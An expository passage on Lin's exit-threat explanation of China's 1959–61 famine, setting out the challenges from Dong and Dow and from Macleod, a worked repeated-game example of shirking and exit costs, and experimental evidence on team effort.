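*Voluntary versus Enforced Team Effort* (Keser and Montmarquette, 2011) describes Lin's 1990 explanation of China's famine, which depends on the threat of leaving. According to Lin, members of farm cooperatives worked hard before 1958 because anyone could return to private farming. If some members shirked, the others could leave, and the shirkers would lose the benefit of working with them. Members of the later communes could no longer make that threat.

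Two papers challenged the reasoning. Dong and Dow (1993), in *Does Free Exit Reduce Shirking in Production Teams?*, questioned whether a right to leave makes people work harder. Macleod (1993), in *The Role of Exit Costs in the Theory of Cooperative Teams*, examined the case for exit costs. According to Keser and Montmarquette's summary, Macleod argued that people who work together repeatedly can punish a shirker later, but the punishment is less effective if he can go elsewhere. A successful cooperative may therefore need exit costs, the opposite of what Lin proposed.

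Both arguments can hold in the repeated game with b = 1.5. Suppose two farmers expect to work together for five seasons, and one gains 0.5 by shirking in the first. If neither can leave and the other retaliates by shirking, he loses 1 in each of the four remaining seasons, a total of 4. If he can return to a private plot worth 0.3 a season, he loses only 2.8 in total. If the plot is worth 0.9, he loses 0.4, which is less than he gained, so the prospect of losing the partnership no longer deters him.

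However, Lin's threat of leaving works only if a hard-working farmer would earn more alone than alongside shirkers. The right to leave is therefore most useful when private farming is better than a failing collective but clearly worse than a working one. An economic model by Putterman and Skillman also tries to reconcile Lin with Macleod through the cost of leaving.

The Nottingham experiment supports Lin's mechanism on a small scale, since students contributed more when a partner could see their contribution and withdraw. But one withdrawal ended the project in the experiment, while a large collective would lose little if a single family left. Members of a farm also differ in strength and skill. Keser and Montmarquette compared people who chose team pay with people who were assigned it, and according to Nosenzo and Tufano, the choice raised effort only when team members were equally productive.

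None of this establishes what caused the famine. The communes were also much larger than the cooperatives they replaced, and in the same years the government requisitioned large amounts of grain and moved farm workers into industry. To isolate the effect of the right to leave, historians would need to compare similar farms that lost it at different times, but almost the whole countryside lost it within a few months.
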